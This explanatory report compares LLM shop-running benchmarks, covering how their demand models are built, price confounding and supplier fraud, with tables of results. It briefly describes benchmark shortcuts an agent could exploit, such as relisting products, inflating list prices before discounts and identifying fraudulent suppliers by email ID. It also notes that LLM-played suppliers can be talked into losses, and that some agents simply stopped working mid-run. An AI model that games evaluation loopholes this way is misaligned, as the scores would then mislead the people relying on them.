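These are averages over three runs or three people. The best agent reached 27.3% of the human result. Its average order was worth about RMB 61, close to the people's RMB 64, and its margin was higher, so the people did better because they sold far more. They kept switching to products in season. In December and January, their typical listing was in greater demand than 80% of the catalogue. The simple rule, which uses no hidden information, beat six of the sixteen combinations of model and harness.

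Three runs is a small sample for results that vary this much. The standard deviation for Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes was 55% of its mean, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck. The gap between agents and people is much larger, though three people are also a small sample.

Some agents stopped working. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store could not recover, and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 turns. Qwen3.7-Max once misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left.

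In MerchantBench, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak listings would send more visitors to the others, and its shelf shrank from 47 products to three. Demand for each listing is independent in this benchmark, and the prompt had warned that empty slots reduce exposure. In a real shop, though, some customers who could not find one electric fan would buy another. RetailBench includes this kind of substitution by having products in the same category compete for customers.

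### From sales records to a demand model

How simulated customers react to an agent's prices depends on the price elasticity of demand. This is the percentage change in the quantity customers want when the price rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of −2, a 1% price rise reduces demand by about 2%. The simplest way to estimate elasticity is to plot the logarithm of a product's weekly sales against the logarithm of its price and fit a straight line, whose slope is the elasticity.

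RetailBench uses a more elaborate model. Each product on the shelf has an "attraction":

A = exp(α + βp + noise)

Here α is the product's basic appeal, p is its price, and β is its price sensitivity, which is normally negative and varies smoothly over the year. Reviews and news then raise or lower A. The combined attraction of a category's products determines how many of the day's customers buy from it, and the program divides those purchases among the products in proportion to their attraction.

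MerchantBench instead replays the real orders for each product and date, with adjustments:

expected orders = D × w × r × ℓ × (p / p_ref)^(−ε)

D is the number of orders in the records for that day, w spreads them over the hours, r depends on the store's rating, and ℓ depends on the listing's age. The last factor compares the agent's price with a reference price, and ε is the absolute value of the elasticity. If ε is 1.5 and the agent charges 25% more than the reference price, the price factor is 0.72. With a D of 10, the store can then expect about seven orders that day, assuming full exposure and a good rating.

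Replaying orders preserves how real demand changes with seasons and fashions. But the records come from a wholesale site, so the method assumes that a reseller's customers want the same things on the same days. The listing-age factor also creates a possible shortcut. Exposure starts at 20%, reaches 100% after two weeks and then declines towards 10%. A listing up for 300 days gets about 16%, so, as the formula is written, an agent could increase a product's exposure by removing the old listing and creating a new one.

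### When price and demand move together

Suppose a shop sells 100 paper lanterns a week at €10. During four festival weeks, it charges €12 and sells 180 a week. A line fitted to the logarithms of price and sales has a slope of +3.2, as if customers preferred higher prices. A simulator with that slope would predict sales of over 900 a week at €20, and an agent would learn to keep raising the price.

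If the true elasticity is −2, a price of €12 in an ordinary week would reduce sales to 69. The festival multiplied demand by 2.6, and the fit attributed the whole increase to the price. This error is called price confounding, and it occurs when something else that affects sales also affects the price.

Adding a festival variable to the model would not help, because the shop always charges €12 during the festival and €10 otherwise. The builder needs weeks in which the price changed for an unrelated reason. The shop could create them by choosing €10 or €12 at random each week, including festival weeks. Without such an experiment, the builder can look for an instrument, something that affects sales only by changing the price. A rise in the wholesale cost of lanterns might qualify. The builder would then estimate elasticity using only the price changes that the instrument explains.

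The confounding often went the other way at Dominick's. In *Why Don't Prices Rise During Periods of Peak Demand?*, Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi (2003) found that the chain's prices tended to fall when seasonal demand peaked. Chicago Booth's *Why High Demand Doesn't Always Mean High Price* gives examples such as tuna during Lent and beer around the Fourth of July. If the lantern shop cut its price to €8 in a week when the festival doubled demand, it would sell about 313 lanterns. The fit would then give an elasticity of −5.1 instead of −2, and an agent in a simulator built on that fit would discount too much.

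RetailBench's seasonal adjustment can correct only part of this, because it is a single smooth wave over 52 weeks, which can represent summer and winter but not a one-week holiday. Advertising is another problem, since a shop often advertises the products it discounts. According to the Kilts Center for Marketing's *Dominick's Data Manual* (2013), Dominick's did not mark promotions consistently, so a builder cannot reliably separate the effect of advertising from the effect of a lower price.

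The error can be large. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, studied 389,890 randomised prices for 409 products in 82 supermarkets in the American Midwest. The randomised prices gave an average elasticity of −0.34, while ordinary price changes at 34 other stores in the chain over the same period gave about −2.0. If a shop pays €5 for an item and sells 100 units at €10, raising the price to €12 would lower profit from €500 to €486 at an elasticity of −2 but increase it to €658 at −0.34.

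Bray and his colleagues also tried several instruments, including wholesale prices and the chain's prices elsewhere, but none closed the gap. This makes randomisation look much safer than a statistical correction. But Roemheld, who reviewed a later version, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, thought the experimental figures implied implausibly large opportunities for profit. A second, anonymous reviewer suggested that part of the gap might come from the shape of the demand curve that the researchers assumed.

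The shape of the demand curve matters in a simulator because an agent can try extreme prices. MerchantBench's formula has the same elasticity at every price. With an elasticity of −0.34, each doubling of the price would reduce sales by only 21%, so an agent could increase its profit indefinitely by charging more. In RetailBench's formula, customers become more sensitive to price as it rises, which prevents this as long as β is negative.

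Neither benchmark's paper describes using randomised prices or instruments. RetailBench's builders might have been able to use randomised prices, because Dominick's ran randomised experiments in more than 25 product categories. However, the weekly sales files don't show which prices were experimental, so a builder would have to find that out elsewhere. The oracle's pricing rule has the same weakness as the naive fit. Given the lantern shop's records, it would choose the festival price of €12, because that price had the highest average profit.

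MerchantBench has a related problem with shopping festivals. Suppose a product's orders triple during a festival when its supplier cuts the price by 15%. With an elasticity of −2, the discount multiplies orders by 1.38 and the festival itself multiplies them by 2.17. But the reference price in the formula is the same every day, so an agent that charges its normal price still gets three times its normal orders, including the increase due to a discount it did not offer.

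### When the shelf was empty

Stockouts cause a different error. Suppose the lantern shop sells 80 a week at €10 and has some left over. When it cuts the price to €8, 125 customers a week want a lantern, but it has only 90 to sell. Its sales records therefore understate demand at €8 by 28%. They also give an elasticity of −0.5 when the true figure is −2, because the shop ran out only at the lower price.

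A model of lost sales can correct this if the builder knows when the shop sold out. It looks for the demand curve that makes all the records most likely, using the probability that demand was exactly 80 for a week that ended with stock left over, and the probability that it was 90 or more for a week that sold out. Hourly records also help, because if the last lantern sold on Thursday evening, the builder can use the earlier rate of sales to estimate what the shop would have sold by Sunday.

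These methods need records of stock as well as sales. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset on fresh food, marks stockouts so that researchers can estimate the missing demand. The weekly sales files from Dominick's contain units sold, prices and margins but no stock levels. Zhang and colleagues probably avoided the worst cases by choosing products with complete records, but weekly totals don't show whether a product was out of stock for a day.

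Real shortages may have reduced the sales recorded in both benchmarks' data, and neither paper describes a correction for this. Shortages could therefore lower an agent's sales twice, once through the data and again in the simulation. MerchantBench adds random delistings and shortages to order histories that may already be low on days when a supplier had run out. RetailBench estimates demand from recorded sales, then limits the agent's sales to the stock on hand.

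### What the builders leave out

Zhang and colleagues say RetailBench omits competition, promotions, labour constraints, coordination between stores and strategic behaviour by suppliers, among other things. Some of the extra sales at low prices in the 1990s records came from advertising. Because RetailBench has no promotions, an agent that cuts a price may get that increase without advertising.

Shi and colleagues do not give a similar list. Their demand formula has no term for rival shops' prices, so a competitor cannot undercut the agent. Suppliers change their prices at random. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), who later built the online-store simulation *E-Commerce Bench*, point out that neither RetailBench nor MerchantBench lets an agent negotiate with suppliers or includes suppliers who try to cheat it.

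## E-Commerce Bench: a year of trading built on Taobao and Tmall data

E-Commerce Bench simulates a year of online trading and adds haggling with suppliers, about a quarter of whom cheat. Alibaba's Qwen language-model team released the benchmark in August 2026 with colleagues from the company's Taobao and Tmall marketplaces. Fan and colleagues tested 18 models in it, including four from the Qwen family.

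### The agent's year

The agent starts on 1 January 2026 with ¥100,000 and tries to have as much money as possible 365 days later. It can run up to four online stores at once, each of a different type, such as beauty or food. A store costs ¥500 to open and ¥60 to ¥130 a day to run. The agent stocks its stores from a catalogue of 6,886 products sold by 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent.

The agent has 18 tools, and all except the one that ends the day take simulated time to use. A working day has 600 minutes. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, opening a store takes 60, and sending a message takes 30, whether it goes to one supplier or ten. Checking the bank, the warehouse and one store every morning would take more than 18 working days over the year, whereas looking things up takes no time in RetailBench.

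The harness removes the oldest messages once the transcript reaches 120,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agent has to save anything it will need later, using up to 20 notes. At the end of the year, the grader adds up the money in the agent's three accounts. Unsold stock counts for nothing, although the agent can sell it off beforehand for 10% of what it paid.

### How much customers buy

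The demand model multiplies seven numbers to find how many units of a product customers want on a given day:

demand = base × price × weekend × promotion × season × events × reputation

| Factor | What determines it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Monthly sales in the product's category, scaled down to one store | Same for every product in a category |
| Price | The agent's price after discounts, compared with a public reference price | 1 at the reference price |
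| Weekend | Day of the week | 1 or 1.3 |
| Promotion | The discount offered in a sale that the store has joined | 1 to 3.5 |
| Season | Store type and month | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| Events | Storms, heatwaves, product recalls and other news | 0.2 to 3 |
| Reputation | Units shipped so far, less penalties for returns and cancellations | 0.15 to 1 |

Two capacity terms then reduce the result:

expected sales = demand × K₁ / (K₁ + D₁) × K₂ / (K₂ + D₂)

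K₁ is the capacity of the product's category, and D₁ is the total demand for everything the store stocks in that category. K₂ and D₂ are the same quantities for the whole store, with D₂ calculated after applying the category term. Finally, the program rounds to a whole number of units and limits sales to the available stock.

On one Saturday during a promotion, the seven factors put expected demand for an accessory at 128.2 units, but the store sold nine. The category term divided demand by 7.5, to about 17 units, and the store term roughly halved that.

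Dividing by 7.5 means demand in the category was 6.5 times its capacity. At that level, extra demand adds very few sales. On a weekday, demand would have been 23% lower, but the category's total sales after the first capacity term only about 4% lower. An agent that has filled a category with similar products therefore gains little from adding another or joining a sale. The agent has to infer this from its sales, because no tool reports the capacities.

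The price factor takes one of four forms, depending on the category. In 44 of the 60 categories, a lower price always attracts more customers until the capacity terms take effect. In the other 16, the factor is 1 − η(r − 1)², where r is the agent's price divided by the reference price and η is between 2.8 and 5.8. Demand in these categories peaks at the reference price and falls equally on either side. With an η of 4, a 20% discount would reduce demand by 16%. It is hard to believe that demand peaks at exactly the reference price in about a quarter of categories, even though some shoppers distrust a bargain.

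Promotions can backfire in these categories. The year's biggest sale multiplies demand by up to 3.5 for stores that offer 30% off, but it also doubles η. If a product has an η of 4 and its normal price equals the reference price, the discount would cut the price factor to 0.28. Multiplying that by 3.5 gives 0.98, so the store would attract slightly fewer customers than usual while charging 30% less.

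The formula also rewards the familiar trick of raising a list price before discounting it. An agent could raise its list price by 43% and then take 30% off, so that customers pay the reference price. The price factor would stay at 1, but the promotion factor would still be 3.5, because it depends only on the advertised discount and simulated customers do not remember earlier prices.

### From purchase to cash

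The agent pays suppliers immediately but waits for its own revenue. For example, it pays ¥2,447 upfront for 40 units of a mid-priced accessory at the supplier's opening quote. The goods then have to arrive and sell. The agent has two days to ship each sale before the platform cancels it.

Once the agent ships the goods, the platform deducts a 2% commission and puts the rest in escrow, a holding account from which it also pays refunds. Nine days later, the money moves to the agent's platform wallet. The agent must then use a tool to withdraw the money to the bank before spending it. The first cash from the 40 accessories comes back on day 16.

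A run ends after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance, so even a profitable store can go bankrupt. Two runs by GPT-5.5 ended on day 17, before any revenue had reached the wallet. Across all the models' runs, the bank account was overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall.

### Suppliers that follow rules

When a language model plays a supplier, its prices can differ between runs because its replies are partly random. A persuasive agent may also talk it into selling at a loss, a weakness of the suppliers in Vending-Bench. Fan and colleagues did not want their benchmark to become "a jailbreaking contest", a test of how well one model can manipulate another.

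They therefore split each supplier into two layers. A program sets every price and decides whether to accept an offer or walk away. A small language model then puts the decision into words. The agent makes its own offers in a structured block within its message, and the program ignores any arguments in the rest of the message. If the language model misstates a price, the mistake has no effect, because an acceptance must match the program's latest quote.

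Each supplier has a floor, the lowest price it will accept. When it rejects an offer without walking away, it makes a new quote:

new quote = last quote − λ × (last quote − floor) + noise

The share λ is larger for suppliers that urgently need a sale. If the agent has been raising its bids quickly, λ is smaller and the supplier concedes less. The noise comes from a fixed seed, so a supplier responds the same way to the same sequence of offers.

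Ridge Express, one of the honest suppliers, quotes ¥149.81 for a medicine with a resale reference price of ¥199.75. The agent cannot see the supplier's floor price of ¥101.27. GPT-5.6 Sol had bought 50 units at ¥103.11 each and returned on day 83 for another 50. It bid ¥102, then ¥103.11 and then ¥110, while Ridge Express came down from ¥131.44 to ¥118.92 and finally ¥116.74. The agent accepted, paying ¥681.50 more than it had for the previous 50 units.

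During this exchange, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the earlier price and offered immediate payment and repeat business. A real supplier might have conceded, but the pricing rules don't account for any of these things. They don't account for order size either, so the agent cannot earn a discount by buying in bulk. The language model is given a log of past deals and can thank a loyal customer, but the program starts each negotiation with the same floor.

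The opening quotes are also more informative than a real supplier's would be. In all 60 categories, they fall about halfway between the floor and the reference price. Anyone who knows this can estimate the floor by doubling the quote and subtracting the reference price. For Ridge Express, that gives ¥99.87, within 1.5% of the true floor.

A quarter of the honest suppliers are what Fan and colleagues call "candid". By the published formula, a candid supplier has about a one-in-three chance of accepting a bid at its floor in the first round, rising to nearly one in two by the fourth. An agent that kept bidding slightly above the estimated floor would usually succeed within four rounds. No model bargained nearly that well on average. Accepting every opening quote would capture about 50% of the range between reference price and floor, and the models captured 60% to 81%.

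### How suppliers cheat

Each fraudulent supplier uses one of five scams. Three work during the negotiation: a ¥1,000 membership fee for discounts that never arrive, a false promise of a cheaper next order, and invented deadlines. The lowest price these suppliers will accept is, on average, about 22% higher than that of honest suppliers. The other two scams take effect after payment, when some suppliers deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods and others send defective stock that customers return at least 40% of the time.

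The agent can't identify fraudulent suppliers from their opening quotes, but the first three kinds lower their quotes more slowly, by 0.8% to 1.7% of the reference price at a time, compared with 3.9% to 9.9% for honest suppliers. The suppliers that cheat on delivery bargain like honest ones, so the agent has to notice the missing goods or the returns. It can overlook missing goods because the arrival notice doesn't repeat the quantity it ordered.

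GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18.5% of its purchasing money with fraudulent suppliers, an average of ¥689,100 a run, and ranked 16th of 18 on fraud avoidance. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 0.1% and ranked first. The models contacted fraudulent suppliers at similar rates, close to those suppliers' share of the list, but differed in how often they then bought from them. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered from 4.0% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 31.7%. The models were tricked into paying membership fees only three times in 90 runs.

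Fraud does limited damage to the final score because most of the goods still arrive. If a dishonest supplier charged Ridge Express's ¥116.74 and delivered 65% of the order, each unit received would cost about ¥180, which is below the reference price. An agent can therefore be careless about fraud and still finish first. Carelessness would lower the score much more if dishonest suppliers took the money and delivered nothing.

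Fan and colleagues disclose that email addresses reveal which suppliers are fraudulent. Each address ends in an identification number, and within every category the honest suppliers have the lower numbers. The models' choices of which suppliers to contact suggest that none used this clue. A model trained on the benchmark might not need the clue, since the code is public and the same suppliers are dishonest in every run.

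### Platform data and hand-made numbers

Fan and colleagues used masked data from a real e-commerce platform for the products, categories, return-rate tiers, monthly sales bands and holiday calendar. They gave the shopping festivals fictional names so that a model could not set prices based on what it remembered about the real ones.

The researchers created the remaining inputs by hand after studying the platform's logs. These include price elasticities, seasonal patterns, reputation settings and supplier characteristics. Elasticity is hard to estimate from ordinary sales even with good statistical methods, as the supermarket experiments showed, and a handmade figure is even rougher.

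Even the real sales figures matter less than in MerchantBench, which replays each product's daily orders. E-Commerce Bench uses the midpoint of a category's monthly sales band, so a bestseller and an obscure product in the same category start with equal demand. It then multiplies that midpoint by a setting for the store type, which ranges from 0.2 for shoes and bags to 9.0 for food and drink.

Some of the suppliers' numbers look more like game settings than measurements. For example, opening quotes are halfway to the floor in every category. Profit margins also follow the benchmark's difficulty levels. Suppliers to the four "easy" store types will accept 18% to 38% of the reference price on average, while suppliers to the four "hard" types want 54% to 86%. The easy stores are also the cheapest to run. In a real market, such easy profits would attract competitors who cut prices, but the demand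 formula contains no rival shops.

The benchmark also gives agents some misleading information. In 20 of the 60 categories, which contain about a quarter of the products, the market research tool describes returns as low or very low even though 20% to 35% of goods come back. An agent that trusts the tool will underestimate its costs until it has bought some stock and checked the actual rate, so part of its loss is due to a mistake in the benchmark.

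Fan and colleagues do not report checking simulated outcomes against those of real merchants. Alibaba seems well placed to do this because its marketplaces hold real shops' histories. It could enter a shop's past stock and prices into the simulator and compare the simulated sales and returns with the real ones. A large mismatch would reveal a problem, though a match would prove little about prices the shop never charged.

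The benchmark also has no reference strategy or human result to compare an agent's final assets with, whereas Shi and colleagues obtained a human result for MerchantBench. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether multiplying the opening cash by 14 is excellent or modest.

### Results

Each model went through the simulated year five times. The table shows average final assets, how much they varied between runs, and the share of purchasing money that went to fraudulent suppliers. The last column measures learning from repeat purchases, where lower is better.

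| Model | Final assets (¥ thousand) | Standard deviation | Spent with fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs | Repeat-price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 18.5% | 0 | 1.22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 188 | 3.5% | 0 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 616 | 16.6% | 2 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 231 | 5.4% | 0 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 111 | 6.1% | 0 | 0.83 |
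| GLM 5.2 (high effort) | 301 | 124 | 2.0% | 0 | 1.43 |
| Kimi K3 | 265 | 110 | 5.9% | 0 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 111 | 0.1% | 0 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 266 | 15.0% | 2 | 1.27 |
| GLM 5.1 | 226 | 192 | 6.5% | 0 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 190 | 100 | 9.0% | 0 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 190 | 79 | 2.1% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 134 | 9.9% | 0 | 1.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 130 | 12.6% | 2 | 1.38 |
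| GLM 5.2 (maximum effort) | 115 | 71 | 19.7% | 0 | 1.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 14 | 17.2% | 0 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47 | 28 | 10.7% | 0 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 11 | 20.1% | 4 | 1.86 |

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1,431,425. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 is large compared with the variation between runs, but the models from sixth to tenth place are too close to rank with confidence. GPT-5.5 had the most uneven results. Its three surviving runs averaged about ¥1.18 million, but two bankruptcies pulled its overall average down to ¥702,000. GLM 5.2 appears twice because Fan and colleagues tested it at two levels of reasoning effort. It earned less than half as much at the higher level.

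GPT-5.6 Sol often charged more than the reference price, which increases returns in this simulation. Customers returned 23% of what it sold, and its refunds averaged ¥1.62 million a run, more than its final assets. The high prices evidently still earned more than the extra returns cost. Claude Fable 5 made more profit per tool call, ¥479 against ¥363, but used 60% fewer calls. The final score does not deduct the cost of calls, although a company using the agent would have to pay for them.

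Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, some because the agent bought more than it could sell. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on the first day and soon spent three fifths of its money on stock. Half of its orders went to fraudulent suppliers. It sold only 1,428 units in 130 days while storage fees rose above ¥400 a day, and it went bankrupt in May.

Most agents rarely changed their prices. Price changes made up 0.66% of all tool calls, and half of the models averaged fewer than three a year. The agents therefore explored little of the demand model, and its hand-made elasticities may have affected these scores less than they would affect the scores of an agent that experimented with prices.

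The fixed rules make the runs more comparable than they would be if language models fully controlled the suppliers, but some differences remain. Fan and colleagues attribute gaps in the results entirely to the agents' decisions, though they acknowledge that the wording of suppliers' messages and their advertised delivery times can vary between runs. The wording can affect whether an agent spots fraud, and a late delivery can delay sales.

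### Learning from repeat purchases

A supplier's minimum price for a product stays the same all year, so a low price an agent got in March is evidence that the supplier can sell at that price in June. Fan and colleagues tested whether agents used such evidence by examining 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers. For each purchase, they measured how much more the agent paid than its own lowest earlier price for the same product from the same supplier.

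Suppose an agent pays ¥103, then ¥105, then ¥110. Compared with the lowest price it has already paid, it overpays by ¥2 on the second order and ¥7 on the third, or ¥9 in total. The average total over all possible orderings of these prices is ¥5.33, so the agent's ratio is 9 / 5.33, or about 1.7. If the prices had fallen from ¥110 to ¥105 to ¥103, the ratio would have been zero. A ratio of 1 means the agent did the same as the average random ordering of its own prices. The benchmark does the same calculation with each price expressed as a share of the bargaining range, and uses 400 random reshuffles instead of every possible ordering.

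Sixteen of the 18 models had ratios above 1, which means they tended to get their best prices early. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at 0.83, was clearly below 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.92, but that could be chance. Seventeen models made a larger share of their deals with fraudulent suppliers in the second half of their runs than in the first.

Forgetting may explain this, since the harness deletes old messages and agents used only 2.1% of their tool calls on notes, which it keeps. But GPT-5.6 Sol remembered its earlier price from Ridge Express and still paid more. Haggling also takes time, and an agent with a growing business may reasonably decide to spend that time elsewhere. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

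The ratio also measures only whether an agent's prices improved, so an agent can score well by starting badly. Multiplying each model's ratio by its reshuffled average gives a rough estimate of how much it overpaid. By this estimate, Claude Fable 5 exceeded its own best earlier prices by about 4% of the bargaining range and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview by about 7%, although Qwen has the much better ratio. Claude Fable 5 also struck better deals overall, capturing 77% of the range against Qwen's 71%.

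### Alibaba's own model

Fan and colleagues disclose that Qwen3.8-Max-Preview is their own model, and they rank four competitors' models above it. They report that it finished 38% ahead of GLM 5.2, the next best model with downloadable weights. With five runs per model, that lead is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Alibaba used the benchmark to promote Qwen3.8-Max at its launch. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reported the ¥416,252 result and called GLM 5.2 the "runner-up", which is true only if proprietary models are excluded.

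According to The Decoder, the Qwen team found that its model performed best after reinforcement learning in around 4,000 environments. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, lists the training data as undisclosed and notes that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model was trained in E-Commerce Bench or a similar simulated shop. If it was, its falling prices on repeat orders might reflect a strategy learned in training rather than an ability to learn from experience during the year.

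## Business Arena: a cross-border shop built on Alibaba.com listings

Business Arena is a simulated export business that Alibaba's Accio team released in August 2026. The agent buys from suppliers on Alibaba.com, the group's international wholesale site, and sells to buyers in several countries. Like E-Commerce Bench, it draws on Alibaba's platform data. Pan and colleagues checked their scores more thoroughly by comparing the agents with strategies they wrote and testing whether the simulator rewards the behaviour they intended.

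### The agent's thirty days

The agent starts with $80,000 and has more than 60 tools for market research, purchasing, pricing, advertising, permits, loans and correspondence with buyers and suppliers. It sets up its shop and then runs it for 30 simulated days. These represent a calendar year, so Christmas comes four or five simulated days after Halloween.

The model works in OpenClaw, a harness that lets it use the shop's tools, keep files and write programs. It decides when to end each day. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged about 8,000 tool calls per run, many of them from scripts it wrote, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 194.

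Overheads are $200 a day plus 0.5% of the value of the stock on hand. The final score is cash, plus 97% of the money that buyers owe or the platform is holding, plus 85% of the cost of unsold stock, minus debts. A shop that never traded would therefore finish with $74,000. The agent can also sell off stock at 85% of cost at any time, so a bad purchase loses much less money than in E-Commerce Bench, where an agent gets back only 10%.

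### What the listings and statistics supply

The catalogue has 135 products and 965 offers from 831 suppliers, whose names the builders masked. Each offer keeps the supplier's country, unit cost, minimum order, stock, delivery time and advertised quality. These are the suppliers' published terms, so they do not show what buyers paid, how much they bought, or whether the goods arrived on time. In the simulation, some suppliers overstate their quality or understate their delivery times, and the agent finds out only after an order arrives.

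Tariff rates come from a World Bank database, and the sudden tariff changes are modeled on past trade disputes such as those between the United States and China. To make a profit, an agent has to charge more than the landed cost, which is the supplier's price plus freight, tariffs, permits and selling costs. Suppose a lamp costs $10 from the supplier, $3 to ship, $2.50 in tariffs and $0.50 in permit fees. An agent that adds 50% to the supplier's price will charge $15, pay the platform an 8% commission of $1.20, and lose $2.20 on each lamp. MiniMax M2.5 made this kind of mistake in one run, selling 98 of its 142 orders for less than their landed cost.

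Selling without a required permit brings a fine:

fine for the k-th violation = max($500, 15% of the order) × min(k, 5)

On small orders, the first five violations cost $500, $1,000, $1,500, $2,000 and $2,500, and every later one costs $2,500. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed that it lacked a permit but never applied for one. It committed 34 violations and paid $80,000 in fines, equal to its starting capital.

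Pan and colleagues modeled seasonal demand using monthly retail statistics from the United States, the European Union and China. They estimated the effects of festivals such as Ramadan, Singles' Day and Black Friday from official figures and industry reports. All these sources describe consumers, but the agent sells to businesses. Shops order Christmas stock months before consumers buy it, so a wholesaler's busy season may not match the retail one.

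The agent can estimate demand from Google Trends data, which the builders adjusted to correlate with the simulator's hidden demand. They report that a policy that correctly interpreted all the public evidence ranked opportunities in nearly the same order as the hidden figures (correlation 0.972) and identified the best country for a category 93.3% of the time. The task therefore tests whether an agent can find and analyse evidence, but real exporters rarely have evidence this good.

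### Buyers and rivals

Demand for each category differs by country and changes with the season, festivals and other events. Prices, advertising and rival offers affect how much of this demand the agent captures. Some buyers send enquiries or ask for bulk quotations. The agent has to work out what these buyers care about and answer with accurate product details, or it may lose the sale. GLM 5.2 answered all 31 enquiries in one run and won about 81% of them.

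The cited outside statistics cover retail sales, search interest, festivals and tariffs, but none measures how strongly wholesale buyers react to price. The builders therefore had to supply much of the buyers' behaviour themselves.

The agent competes with 60 scripted sellers, which follow ten types of pricing rule. If competitors charge $18, $20, $22, $24 and $30 for a product, a "price leader" normally charges 95% of the median price, or $20.90. A "follower" adds 2% to the average of the three lowest prices and charges $20.40. A "liquidator" charges 78% of the median, or $17.16. Other sellers ignore their competitors and charge a multiple of their costs, from 1.3 times for a wholesaler to 3 times for a premium seller. Each day the scripted sellers also restock, set advertising budgets and, in some cases, borrow money.

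Nearly half of the rivals have $5,000 in capital, and 2% have $1 million. Pan and colleagues say this mirrors real marketplaces, but they cite no data for the sizes, the pricing rules or the mix of sellers. The pricing rules are also fixed, so a rival's rule doesn't change when it loses sales to the agent.

### Results

Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each in the same simulated world. The fines in the last column are averages per run.

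| Model | Final net worth ($ thousand) | Standard deviation | Runs ending with at least $80,000 | Fines ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 188.5 | 66.6 | 9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 168.9 | 47.2 | 10 | under 0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 164.2 | 34.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 126.0 | 28.3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 117.5 | 18.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 112.3 | 42.6 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9 | 36.7 | 4 | 6.2 |
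| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 31.8 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 89.4 | 51.0 | 3 | 5.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 55.7 | 30.9 | 1 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.5 | 27.6 | 1 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 48.0 | 31.1 | 0 | 25.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.1 | 35.2 | 1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8 | 46.1 | 1 | 39.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 20.9 | 27.9 | 0 | 51.8 |

The averages range from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of the runs lost money. The bottom six models did worse on average than a shop that never traded.

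Much of that range comes from fines. If each model got its fines back, the bottom six would have between about $66,000 and $80,000, and the gap between the best and worst models would shrink from ninefold to about threefold. This is only a rough adjustment, because a fine also takes away money the agent could have invested, and some of the illegal sales earned a profit. But the builders chose the size of the fines, and smaller fines would have made the weak models look much better.

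The leading models ran their shops differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 52% of its revenue after product, shipping, tariff and insurance costs, and sold 66% of its stock. GPT-5.6 Sol kept only 39% but sold 94%. Claude Opus 4.8 won 84% of the customer enquiries it answered, the highest share of any model, but finished seventh.

The Accio team later tested a small model of its own. The team's *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that the model finished with a net worth of $79,868, compared with $44,751 for its base model, but notes that this does not imply that the shop operated profitably. That is about $5,900 more than the shop would have finished with if left idle.

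### How stable the ranking is

Single-run scores depend heavily on chance. Pan and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between models account for 62.6% of the variation in these scores, and the other 37.4% comes from how individual runs unfolded. Averaging ten runs divides the run-to-run part by ten, so the reliability of a ten-run average is 0.626 / (0.626 + 0.0374), or 0.944.

They also checked the ranking more directly by splitting each model's ten runs at random into two groups of five, ranking the models separately on each group, and comparing the two rankings. Across 50,000 random splits, the average rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The same three models took the top three places in both groups in 98.7% of the splits.

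Both figures look better because some of the models are very weak and easy to tell apart from the strong ones. Some positions in the ranking are still uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about $19,600, but the standard error of that difference is about $25,800, so the lead could easily be luck. The gap between Claude Fable 5 in third place and Gemini 3.5 Flash in fourth is about 2.7 times its standard error, which makes it much harder to attribute to luck.

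Every run also used the same world, with the same random seed. The reliability figures show that repeating the experiment in that world would give a similar ranking. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test the models in several worlds to find out whether the ranking holds elsewhere.

A different simulated shop gives reason for doubt. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, had seven models run an online clothing store for 30 to 45 days in each of 11 scenarios. Five of those models also appear in Business Arena, though the versions may differ slightly:

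| Model | Place among the five in Business Arena | Place among the five in StoreBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 1 |

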